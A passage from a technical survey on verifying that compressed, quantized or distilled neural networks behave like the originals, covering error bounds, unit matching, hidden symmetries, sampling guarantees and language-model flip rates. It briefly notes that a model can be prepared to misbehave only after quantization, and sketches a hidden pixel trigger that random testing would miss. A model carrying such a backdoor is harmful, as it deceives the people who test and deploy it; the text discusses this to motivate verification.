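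A proof of ε-equivalence for ideal arithmetic can in principle be extended to real devices by adding error bounds. If the devices' outputs are within $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ of the ideal outputs of $f$ and $f'$, the computed outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma + \gamma'$. With 32-bit arithmetic and a tolerance such as 0.05, the additional terms will often be negligible, but this must still be proved. Plain Top-1 equivalence has no such tolerance, so small numerical errors can break it near the original network's decision boundaries.

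Integer arithmetic is easier to model exactly because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. A verifier can therefore in principle reproduce the device's computation bit for bit. To do so, it must match every detail of the implementation, including how ties are rounded. In QEBVerif's small example, the input $(9, 5)$ gives a hidden value of exactly 2.5 steps. If the device rounds this up to 3, the output error is about 0.009. If it rounds halves to the nearest even number, as Debbas and colleagues assume, the hidden value becomes 2 and the error is 0.071, which exceeds the reported maximum of 0.067.

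Rescaling is another such detail. A neuron's sum of integer weights times integer inputs has a different scale from its output, so it has to be converted. QEBVerif assumes scales that are powers of two. *I-Parakeet* (2026), which describes a speech recognizer that runs entirely in integers, allows other scales and replaces the conversion factor with an integer multiplication followed by a right bit shift. For example, a factor of 0.3 might become 77/256, or about 0.3008. Converting a sum of 1,200 then gives 360.94 instead of 360. A plain shift drops the fraction and returns 360, while a shift with rounding returns 361.

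A verifier needs implementation details as well as the weights and layer structure. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that exchange formats such as ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, omit too many of these details, so the few existing studies usually verify C code. *CEG4N* writes both networks as C programs in double precision. This fixes the order of operations, but the proof holds only for a device that computes in the same way. The quantized network needs its own check even if the original tested well, because someone can prepare a model to misbehave only after quantization.

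## Retrained and distilled networks whose hidden units do not match

Pruning and quantization leave each surviving unit in its place, but training from scratch and distillation do not. A tool that pairs units by position may then pair the wrong ones, as a network with one input and two hidden units shows. On the region $[-1, 1]$, let

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

and let $f'$ be the same network with its hidden units swapped, so that its first unit computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ and its second computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$. The outgoing weights move with the units, so both networks output $x$ for every input.

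Suppose a verifier pairs the units by position and bounds their differences with intervals. Within each pair, the values differ by something in $[-1, 1]$. The outgoing weight changes from 1 to $-1$ in the first pair and from $-1$ to 1 in the second. The usual difference rule then gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{first pair:} \quad & -1\,[-1, 1] - 2\,[0, 1] = [-3, 1],\\
\text{second pair:} \quad & 1\,[-1, 1] + 2\,[0, 1] = [-1, 3],
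\end{aligned}
$$

and the output difference lies in the sum, $[-4, 4]$. Ignoring the pairing does better. Interval analysis of each network alone gives an output range of $[-1, 1]$, and subtracting one range from the other gives $[-2, 2]$.

With the right pairing, the units and their weights are identical and the bound is 0. Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ also gives 0 without any pairing, if the verifier keeps symbolic bounds. Both outputs are then $x - 0$ on $[0, 1]$ and $0 - (-x)$ on $[-1, 0]$. Even the wrong pairing gives 0 after the split, because every unit is stable and the two errors cancel as expressions in $x$.

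A missing pairing can therefore make equivalence much harder to prove, but it doesn't affect whether the networks are equivalent. For example, suppose each of $n$ inputs has its own pair of units like the one above, and the results are added up. With the right pairing, one pass proves a difference of zero for any $n$. Without it, a verifier that splits input ranges has to cut every range at zero to get an exact bound, which produces $2^n$ boxes, or over a million for 20 inputs.

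### What can be missing between two networks

People often say that two separately trained networks have no correspondence between their hidden layers. Taken literally, this is false. Let $h_k(x)$ and $h'_k(x)$ be the hidden vectors of the two networks after $k$ layers on input $x$, and suppose both networks have $L$ layers. Define

$$R_k = \{(h_k(x),\, h'_k(x)) \mid x \in X\}.$$

This is the set of activation pairs that arise from the same input, and it always meets the start and step conditions for a simulation relation. $R_0$ contains $(x, x)$ for every $x$ in $X$. Any pair in $R_{k-1}$ comes from some input $x$, and applying the next layer of each network gives the pair that $x$ produces there, which is in $R_k$. $R_L$ consists of the pairs $(f(x), f'(x))$, so the output condition holds exactly when the networks are ε-equivalent.

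Every pair of ε-equivalent networks of equal depth thus has a simulation proof, whatever their widths and however they were trained, as expected from the general completeness theorems. The relation is also the smallest possible, since by induction every other simulation relation must contain it. The boxes and zonotopes used in differential verification are therefore simpler shapes that contain this relation.

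The definition of $R_k$ runs both networks from the input, so checking the output condition on $R_L$ is the original problem again. There may be no relation simple enough to check one layer at a time, with a short description and a step condition that involves only the next layer of each network. For ReLU networks on a polyhedral region, $R_k$ is a finite union of polyhedra, at most one for each combination of neuron states, so one could in principle write it down, but the list may be far too long to be useful.

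In the swapped example, two equations describe the relation well enough: $h'_1 = h_2$ and $h'_2 = h_1$. But a simple relation does not have to be a pairing. On the same region, the network

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x + 1) - 1$$

also outputs $x$. It has a single hidden unit, which is active throughout, while both units of $f$ are unstable. No unit of $g$ is a copy of any unit of $f$, and yet the hidden values always satisfy $g_1 = h_1 - h_2 + 1$. A tool that looks only for pairings would miss this equation.

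### Recovering a lost pairing

If the right pairing of hidden units exists but nobody has recorded it, an algorithm may be able to find it. The best-known methods come from model merging, which averages the weights of two trained networks to make one and works badly if their units are in different orders. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts a 2022 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that two networks trained by stochastic gradient descent will probably be linearly mode connected after the units of one are reordered, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

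Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave three algorithms for finding the order. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and looks for the permutation $P$ that brings the activations of a layer closest together. In the form given in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025), with $z_i$ and $z'_i$ for the two networks' activations on input $i$, it solves

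$$\min_P \sum_i \|z_i - P z'_i\|^2.$$

Reordering a vector does not change its length, so minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing $\sum_i z_i \cdot P z'_i$. This is a linear assignment problem, in which each possible pair of units has a score and the task is to match the units one-to-one with the highest total score. Standard algorithms solve it quickly. In the swapped example, on the inputs $-1$ and 1, the units of $f$ have activations $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and those of $f'$ have $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Pairing by position scores 0 and the swap scores 2, so the algorithm finds the right pairing.

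Weight matching compares the weights directly. It needs no data and takes less compute, but according to *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* it is less accurate because it ignores the data. The third method, the straight-through estimator, learns a permutation that lowers the loss of the averaged network. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that it performs best of the three but needs an extra training phase.

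These methods are attractive for verification because they are harmless. Reordering the units of $f'$ leaves its function unchanged, so the verifier can accept a permutation from any source without trusting the algorithm or data behind it. A bad permutation slows verification but cannot make a false property look proved. Rescaling is also harmless, since multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes nothing in exact arithmetic. A unit $\text{ReLU}(10x)$ with outgoing weight 0.1 is equivalent to $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with outgoing weight 1, but a tool that compares the two units directly will compute a large difference, so it makes sense to rescale before verifying.

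*Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) tested unit matching between networks and randomly shuffled copies of themselves, which is the easy case because a perfect pairing exists. Over five random shuffles, weight matching and the paper's own method recovered every unit's position, regardless of depth or width. A competing method did not recover the exact order on any of the three networks tested.

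Separately trained networks are harder. Ainsworth and colleagues matched independently trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset so well that the loss did not rise between them. This result concerns an average over data, so it does not bound the difference between any two paired units, and verification requires such bounds for every input in the region. They also give a counterexample to the theory that all trained networks lie in one basin of the loss after reordering. *Model Merging* adds that the loss can stay high between well-aligned networks because the means and spreads of their activations differ. Correcting those statistics greatly reduces this problem, but it only improves the merged network and proves nothing about the two networks that were merged.

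Most of this work concerns feedforward and convolutional networks. According to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), the symmetries of transformers, the networks used in language models, are relatively underexplored.

### Relations looser than a pairing

A distilled student usually has fewer units than its teacher, so their units cannot be paired one to one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a hierarchy of transformations for aligning networks, from permutations through sparse weighted mixtures of units to rotations and arbitrary invertible matrices. The looser ones can match many units in one network to one unit in the other.

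A verifier could in principle use such a match. Let $T_k$ be a matrix that predicts the replacement's hidden vector from the original's after layer $k$, and let $e_k = h'_k - T_k h_k$ be the error of the prediction. Substituting $h'_{k-1} = T_{k-1}h_{k-1} + e_{k-1}$ shows that, before the ReLU, the error in layer $k$ is

$$W'_k e_{k-1} + (W'_k T_{k-1} - T_k W_k)\,h_{k-1} + (b'_k - T_k b_k).$$

This is ReluDiff's rule when every $T_k$ is the identity, and the same rule after matching hidden units when every $T_k$ is a permutation. In general, the middle term replaces the change in weights. A match is useful to a verifier if $W'_k T_{k-1}$ is close to $T_k W_k$ in every layer, which one can check by multiplying matrices.

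The ReLU limits which maps $T_k$ work well. If each row of $T_k$ has one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, then $\text{ReLU}(T_k s) = T_k\,\text{ReLU}(s)$, and the ReLU cannot make the error larger. This covers permutation, rescaling and a student that keeps only some of the teacher's units. If a row mixes several units, the ReLU introduces a new error when some of them are active and others are inactive. Suppose a student unit stands for the average of two teacher units whose ReLU inputs are 1 and $-1$. The average of the inputs is 0, so the student unit outputs 0, while the average of the teacher's outputs is 0.5. Rotations mix many units at once and would usually produce larger errors.

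The differential tools described earlier all work with one-to-one pairs. Extending them in this way might help with some students, but ordinary distillation trains the student only to match outputs, so it gives no reason to expect that suitable matrices exist.

### When the function fixes the weights

One might hope that networks with the same behaviour must have the same hidden units underneath, so that a pairing always exists to be found. For exact equality, this is sometimes true. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, consider networks with a single output whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose hidden layers have at least two units. For every such architecture and every bounded open region, they construct a network with the following property. Any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function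 on the region has the same weights, up to permutation and positive scaling. (The second network has to be "general", a condition that excludes degenerate cases and that almost all networks meet.)

The proof recovers the hidden units from the shape of the function. A ReLU network's output is a surface made of flat pieces, which meet along folds where some unit switches between active and inactive. The fold of a first-layer unit is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in higher ones, and it determines that unit's weights and bias up to scaling. Folds from later layers bend where they cross folds from earlier layers. In the constructed network, enough folds cross to identify which ones come from the first layer. Phuong and Lampert recover that layer's weights, remove the layer, and repeat the argument on the remaining network.

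Phuong and Lampert's abstract says that permutation and scaling are the only transformations that preserve the function, meaning that no other transformation does so for every network of a given shape. A particular network can still have others, and many do. Phuong and Lampert note that if too few folds cross, one cannot tell from the function which layer a fold came from.

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call any further freedom of this kind a hidden symmetry. They extend the earlier result to architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input, such as the ACAS Xu networks. For these architectures, the weight settings without hidden symmetries form a set of positive measure, meaning that weights drawn at random from a suitable distribution have a nonzero probability of being in it. The settings with hidden symmetries also form a set of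 positive measure, for every architecture with at least one hidden layer.

Grigsby and colleagues describe several ways in which hidden symmetries arise. A unit may be inactive for every input and stay that way when its weights change a little. A later ReLU may flatten out distinctions that earlier layers drew. Or two units in consecutive layers may never be active together, in which case the weight between them has no effect. To see how large that last freedom can be, consider a second-layer unit

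$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(-x) + w\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\bigr).$$

If $x$ is negative, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is zero and $w$ does not affect the output. If $x$ is positive and $w \le 0$, the unit is inactive, so the value of $w$ still does not matter. Changing $w$ from 0 to $-100$ therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input. Differential verification does not immediately establish this. On $[-1, 1]$, the weight change contributes $[-100, 0]$ to the difference before the ReLU, and the computed bound on the difference after it is $[-0.5, 0]$, although the true difference is zero.

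Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues on randomly initialized networks suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper and rises towards 1 as the layers and the input get wider together. Trained networks may behave differently. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) is more encouraging for matching, reporting that a network's weights can often be recovered in practice from its function, up to permutation and scaling, where there are no additional symmetries.

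*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that inspecting layers locally does not always reveal these symmetries. It constructs networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable, but the whole network is not. Two such networks could compute the same function with different weights, and comparing adjacent layers would not explain why.

### Approximate equality on a bounded region

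Neither theorem helps much with compressed networks, because both assume that the functions are exactly equal and the architectures are the same. This rules out a student with fewer units. Phuong and Lampert do allow a bounded region, but they construct the network so that the region contains enough folds. In verification the network is already given, and the region around a data point may contain very few folds. A unit that is active throughout the region leaves no fold there, which is how $g$ and $f$ could agree on $[-1, 1]$ with such different hidden units. They differ outside that region, where $g(-2) = -1$ and $f(-2) = -2$.

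Approximate equality raises a separate question, which Phuong and Lampert mention and set aside: do networks with nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights? This property is known as inverse stability, and in general it fails. Let one network have all its weights equal to zero, and let the other compute

$$100\,\text{ReLU}(x + 0.0001) - 200\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 100\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.0001).$$

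The output is a tent 0.01 high and 0.0002 wide, and zero elsewhere. The networks are 0.01-equivalent on the whole line, but the sides of the tent have a slope of 100, which no network of this size with small weights can produce. As the tent gets narrower, the weights grow without limit, while the output bound stays at 0.01.

*How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) proves a positive result for networks with one hidden layer that share the same incoming weight vectors, provided these vectors all point in different directions and meet a condition on their signs. If the functions computed by two such networks differ by at most $\eta$ on a bounded box, then any parameters that produce the first function are within $C\sqrt{\eta}$ of some parameters that produce the second, where $C$ depends on the size of the box. For example, an output difference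 of at most 0.0001 guarantees parameters within $0.01\,C$. This result is of limited use for matching hidden units, because the pairing is already known when the networks share their incoming weights.

So a proof of ε-equivalence does not imply that the hidden units match, and a failure to match them is no evidence against ε-equivalence.

### Maps flexible enough to relate anything

When a permutation does not line up two networks, a more powerful map, such as a trained network that translates one set of hidden activations into the other, may do so too easily. If the original never sends two inputs to the same hidden vector, then for each layer there is a function that takes $h_k(x)$ to $h'_k(x)$, even if the replacement was trained for some other task. This function contains the same information as the relation $R_k$, and only the output condition can fail.

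Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more elaborate result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their subject is causal abstraction, in which researchers try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map, an invertible function that converts each hidden vector into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. To test the map, they run the network on one input, replace the coordinates for one variable with those from another input, convert the result back into a hidden vector and let the run finish. If the network carries out the algorithm, its output should change the way the algorithm's would.

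By the theorem, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions: there are only countably many inputs; no layer loses information about the input; at every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden vector; and the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

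Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a naming task. The model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something away, and has to supply the name of the recipient. Only the two largest models learned to do this. With a flexible enough map, though, all the models matched the algorithm perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random and they could not solve the task. Presumably the map itself was performing the algorithm's computation. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their success rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

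Sutter and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data, and they describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. A map they trained on some names failed on others. On a different task, none of their maps got much beyond 50% for one of the three algorithms, apparently because the maps were still not powerful enough.

In a reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but calls the maps the theorem needs "rather gerrymandered". It argues that the network does implement the algorithm on a minimal definition, since the map allows full control over the network's behaviour in the algorithm's terms. But it also argues that a good explanation should predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to support such predictions.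 The paper cites work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict behaviour on variants of a task.

Requiring maps to be linear only partly solves the problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps of bounded size when it defines a network's representations, but notes that alignments are still not unique. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the researcher expected to find, and that more expressive maps increase this risk. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree exactly under all corresponding interventions, this does not show where in the network a given variable is represented.

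The objection matters less for equivalence checking than it might seem, because if a verifier has proved the start, step and output conditions for every input in $X$, the networks are ε-equivalent, however contrived the relation is. The claim concerns one fixed pair of networks on one fixed region, and according to the reply, it is hard to ask for more than such a map provides in that situation. However, a map that scores 100% on sampled inputs has not been proved correct on other inputs, and a successful proof with a very flexible relation is not evidence that the replacement works internally in the same way as the original.

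### Differential verification as the weights drift apart

A wide range of cases falls between a lightly pruned network and a student with nothing in common with its teacher. In these cases, units still have counterparts in the other network, but training has changed their weights. Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without its difference bounds to measure how much the bounds help in such cases. The rice networks are small classifiers that distinguish between two varieties of rice using seven measurements.

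| Networks | Property | Queries | Proofs without difference bounds | Proofs with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5% of units pruned | ε-equivalence | 701 | 23 | 352 |
| Digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | ε-equivalence | 3,200 | 106 | 484 |
| Rice, 10–50% pruned | δ-Top-1 | 640 | 200 | 236 |
| Rice, 10–90% pruned, then retrained | δ-Top-1 | 1,152 | 339 | 347 |
| Particle jets, 10–50% pruned, then retrained | δ-Top-1 | 1,600 | 73 | 77 |

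Difference bounds still help after retraining, but less. They increased the number of proofs fifteenfold for the lightly pruned digit classifiers and between four- and fivefold for the retrained ones. For the rice networks, the gain fell from 18% to 2%. These comparisons are rough because the groups differ in more than retraining. Verifying very small networks hardly requires a pairing, since VeryDiff proved 339 properties of the retrained rice networks without difference bounds.

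On the rice networks, difference bounds gave the largest speedups when the absolute difference between the two networks' weights was below 100. Below 20, the median speedup was over 100-fold, and some exceeded 1,000-fold. These thresholds probably do not apply to other networks. The difference seems to be summed over all weights. If so, a difference of 100 averages about 0.17 per weight in the smallest rice network and 0.014 in the largest.

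The gain was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, on both the rice and the particle-jet data. Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers who plan to verify equivalence make their networks wider rather than deeper.

All of these replacements started from the original's weights, and none was a distilled student or a network trained from scratch. For those networks, the evidence comes from star sets and other methods that don't pair units. The swapped example suggests how the trend continues. Applying VeryDiff's zonotope rules to it with units paired by position bounds the output difference to $[-3, 3]$, while subtracting the two networks' own zonotopes gives $[-1, 1]$. Both bounds are sound, so a tool could compute both and keep the tighter one. A bad pairing would then add some running time but would not loosen the result.

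## Statistical guarantees and reuse of earlier proofs

The proofs described so far cover every input in a region, but the tools that produce them all run out of time once the networks or regions get large enough. Engineers who still need some assurance can settle for a claim about most inputs, or they can give up on equivalence and prove only the property they need, using the original network's proof of that property to help. For language models, most of the evidence comes from measurement.

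### What clean samples prove

A proof of equivalence covers every input $x$ in $X$. A statistical guarantee is the weaker claim that, with confidence $1 - \alpha$, the two networks violate the requirement on at most a fraction $p$ of inputs drawn from a specified distribution $D$. The requirement can be any property that can be checked on a single input, such as an output difference of at most $\varepsilon$ or agreement on the top class.

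Suppose the true violation rate is $p$. The chance that $n$ independent samples from $D$ show no violation is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

If $p$ is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, this chance is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the logarithm is about 3, so $n$ clean samples give 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about $3/n$. This upper bound is 0.1% for 3,000 clean samples and 0.038% for Rane's 7,854 unchanged decisions, which is consistent with the 0.04% given earlier. A single violation among 3,000 samples raises the bound to about 0.16%.

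The 95% describes the test rather than the networks, and means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one such test in 20 would pass.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the networks, their architectures or any neuron pairing, and the only computation is running both networks $n$ times, which makes it attractive for distilled students. However, limiting the disagreement rate to one in a billion takes about three billion samples with no disagreements. The samples also have to be fresh, because a replacement may have been tuned to agree on the inputs used to build it. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) therefore separates equality on a full declared population, which is exact, from equality on the samples used in construction, which needs independent checks.

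Guarantees based on random sampling don't protect against someone who chooses the inputs. Suppose a replacement network misbehaves only when three particular pixels have three particular values out of 256 each. About one in 17 million uniformly random images contains this trigger, so a test of 3,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can produce a violation every time.

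A change in the inputs can do similar damage without an attacker. Suppose the networks disagree only in one rare situation that makes up 0.05% of the test distribution. A test of 3,000 random samples has a 22% chance of missing it. If the device then moves to a place where half of all inputs are of that kind, the violation rate becomes 50%, even though the claim about the old distribution was true. Transferring the limit to the new distribution requires a bound on the shift. If no set of inputs becomes more than 20 times as likely as before, a rate below 0.1% stays below 2%.

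### Certifying a share of the region

SimCert also makes a claim about most inputs, but calculates it without sampling. Li and colleagues define two networks as ε-γ similar on a region $X$ if their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ throughout some part $C$ of $X$, and $C$ fills at least a share $\gamma$ of the volume of $X$. They call $\gamma$ a confidence level, but it is a share of the inputs and is unrelated to the chance that a test gives a misleading result.

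Like NeuroDiff, the tool bounds the difference between paired neurons by linear functions of the input and carries these bounds through both networks. If pruning removed some units and left the surviving weights unchanged, the missing outputs are the only source of error. At the last layer, SimCert has

$$\delta^L(x) \le f(x) - f'(x) \le \delta^U(x),$$

where $\delta^L$ and $\delta^U$ are linear in $x$.

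A worst-case check would compare the extreme values of these functions with $\pm\varepsilon$. SimCert treats $x$ as random and estimates how rarely the functions cross those limits:

$$P\bigl(|f(x) - f'(x)| \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ \ge\ 1 - P(\delta^U > \varepsilon) - P(\delta^L < -\varepsilon).$$

A weighted sum of many independent inputs rarely comes near its extremes, because nearly all the inputs would have to be extreme at once. Two standard inequalities put numbers on this. Let $\delta^U$ have coefficients $c_i$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, let $t = \varepsilon - \mu$ be positive, and let no input range be wider than $K$. Hoeffding's inequality, which an earlier framework called PROVEN uses, and Bernstein's inequality, which SimCert uses, give

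$$P(\delta^U > \varepsilon) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{K^2\sum c_i^2}\right), \qquad P(\delta^U > \varepsilon) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac23 Mt}\right),$$

where $M$ is a largest deviation from the mean. Bernstein's is tighter when the variance is small, which Li and colleagues expect because the two networks are so similar.

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities can both be very loose. In the paper's example, $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, $\delta^L = 0.09x - 0.45$, $\delta^U = 0.03x + 0.40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the limit $\varepsilon$ for 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's for 23.6%. The same linear bounds, used directly, guarantee it for 77.8%, because $\delta^U$ never exceeds 0.43 and $\delta^L$ falls below $-0.5$ only for $x < -5/9$.

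The paper's definition of $M$ as the largest deviation of the whole linear function is also a problem. When $t \le M$, the exponent is less than 1.5 in magnitude, so the probability bound stays above about 22%. When $t > M$, the function cannot reach $\varepsilon$, and a worst-case check would already succeed. With this $M$, the formula could therefore certify 99.99% of a region only where the same linear bounds already certify all of it. The reported results presumably rely on the usual form for sums of independent terms, where $M$ is the largest deviation of any single term.

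On all 45 ACAS Xu networks, Bernstein's inequality gave a narrower range for the share of inputs within $\varepsilon$ than Hoeffding's did. On MNIST, where 15 pixels could vary, it increased the radius certified for 99.99% of inputs from 0.021 to 0.032 for a network with three layers of 1,024 units, and from 0.012 to 0.017 for one with four. The table gives certified radii for pruned classifiers of small colour images. These classifiers have five layers of 2,048 units, and 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary in each image.

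| Share pruned | $\varepsilon$ | Radius for every input | Radius for 99.99%, Hoeffding | Radius for 99.99%, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Excluding 0.01% of the inputs from the guarantee increased the radius by 9% to 20%. The paper's discussion gives the smallest gain as 15.7%, but its table shows 9%. The gain is modest, since the worst-case proof covers every input at a slightly smaller radius and assumes no input distribution.

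SimCert's guarantee depends heavily on the input distribution. The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and that each has its mean at the middle of its range. Suppose the output difference is 0.01 times the sum of 30 inputs, each uniform on $[-1, 1]$. If they are independent, the usual form of Bernstein's inequality shows that the difference exceeds 0.2 in size at most about 0.0012% of the time. If each input keeps the same distribution but all 30 always move together, as neighbouring pixels roughly do when the light changes, the difference exceeds 0.2 in size a third of the time.

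Volume is also a poor measure of the inputs a device will receive. Nearly all the volume of a box around a photograph consists of copies of that photograph with random noise added, so the excluded 0.01% could contain every natural variation of it.

Sampling handles correlated inputs with no extra work if one can draw from the right distribution. About 30,000 samples without a failure support the same 99.99% guarantee with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues compare SimCert with PROVEN and with worst-case bounds but not with plain sampling, which seems the more natural baseline. A calculated bound would have a clearer advantage at failure rates too low to test by sampling.

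### Proving one property again

Engineers often want equivalence only because they have already proved a property of the original network, for instance that a collision-avoidance network never gives certain advice in a certain region. They could instead prove the same property directly for the replacement. The two networks may then still differ in any way that lets both satisfy the property, because the proof covers no other behaviour.

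*MUC-G4* describes how to reuse the first proof instead of starting from scratch. The solver splits the problem by assuming that particular neurons are active or inactive, and uses linear bounds for the rest. Each branch of a successful proof ends in a contradiction, which usually depends on only a few of the branch's assumptions. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a contradictory set of assumptions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

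For example, let $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, and suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.2. Linear bounds alone allow an output of 0.5 at $x = 0$. If the first neuron is inactive, the output is at most 0. If it is active, the output is at most $x - 2x = -x$, which is also at most 0 because $x \geq 0$. The proof therefore has two cores with one assumption each, and the solver does not need to split the second neuron.

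Now suppose quantization changes the first weight from 1 to 1.1. The solver checks both cores with the new weights, finds them still contradictory, and stops. If pruning instead removes the second neuron, the replacement is $\text{ReLU}(x)$. The core in which the first neuron is active is no longer contradictory, so the solver searches that branch and finds the counterexample $x = 1$.

Using the neuron pairing this way is safe because the solver rechecks every core on the new network. The method has no starting point for a student with different layers, because the old assumptions refer to neurons that the student lacks. *MUC-G4* argues that its cores suit pruned networks better than earlier tools that replay the original network's sequence of splits, because pruning may have removed some neurons in that sequence.

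The first experiment used quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and two safety properties. All cores remained valid in 17.4% of cases, at least 95% remained valid in another 76.8%, and at least 90% in the rest. With reuse, verification was on average 14.1 times faster than with the same solver starting from scratch, and over a third of the queries that the plain solver had left undecided were settled. Reuse did not help in some cases, mostly where the property was false.

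Pruning affected the proofs more. The second experiment used eight digit classifiers with 20 to 200 hidden units, each with 20% of its connections removed. At least 80% of the cores remained valid in 47.2% of cases, but at most 20% remained valid in 16.7% of cases. The average speedup was 9.2x, but reuse made verification much slower in three cases.

The two averages exclude queries on which both versions timed out. The researchers built a simple solver so that the search strategies of existing verifiers wouldn't affect the comparison, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may not be satisfactory. The speedups therefore show that old cores can guide a search, but not that reuse would beat a fast modern verifier such as α,β-CROWN starting from scratch.

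### How often compressed language models change their choice

A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each step is a classification over tens of thousands of classes. Researchers usually compare two models with teacher forcing, giving both the same preceding text at every position and counting how often their top tokens differ. This count doesn't include how one changed token would affect the text that follows.

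Measured rates of top-token disagreement vary widely. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the top token changed at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%) when Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) was stored at 5.70 bits per weight. The rate for single prompts ranged from 0.4% to 3.9%. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) reports 18.7% for a model with 131 million parameters, most of them at very low precision. That model apparently learned its weights at low precision, so some of the disagreement may come from training.

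The widest survey is by Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. It relates the rate of changed tokens to total variation, which for next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|.$$

A copy's total variation, averaged over positions, was close to the fraction of its top tokens that changed. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So a copy with an average total variation of 0.02 would typically change about 2% of its top tokens.

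That ratio is an observation. What Almeida Felicio proves is that the top token can change at a position only if the total variation there is at least half the gap between the original's two highest probabilities. This is the margin argument for the Manhattan norm again, since total variation is half that norm. For averages it gives

$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h} \qquad \text{for every } h > 0,$$

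where $F(h)$ is the share of positions whose gap is below $h$. If the average total variation is 0.02 and a tenth of positions have a gap below 0.2, the guaranteed limit is $0.1 + 0.2 = 30\%$, far above the 2% one would expect. In the survey, the measured rates reached a median of 16% of the proved limit.

Reports give the Kullback–Leibler divergence more often than total variation, but it is harder to interpret. In 10.8% of pairs of copies across different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least a tenth, the divergence was smaller for the copy that changed more tokens. Total variation was smaller for that copy in 1.3% of pairs.

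Small software changes also flip close decisions. In 16-bit arithmetic, a median of 1.16% of the original models' steps had an exact tie for the top token. A flip rate of 1% or 2% therefore means little without a baseline for the flips that such changes cause. For models that make single decisions, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes counting only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the engine that runs it or processing inputs in different batches.

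The number of flips also does not determine their effect on accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two pruning methods on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same divergence and nearly the same flip rate on grade-school mathematics problems. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

These measurements give weaker guarantees than one might expect from their token counts, because tokens from the same text are not independent samples. The 6,531 positions in the Qwen3-8B test come from only 15 prompts. To apply the $3/n$ rule to new prompts, one would have to set $n$ to the number of prompts and count an answer as a violation if any of its tokens changed.

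### Exact rules for large models

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that checks equivalence for models with billions of parameters. It compares two programs that are meant to run the same model with the same weights, rather than an original network and a compressed or retrained one. One program comes from the Transformers library and the other from vLLM, a faster system for serving models.

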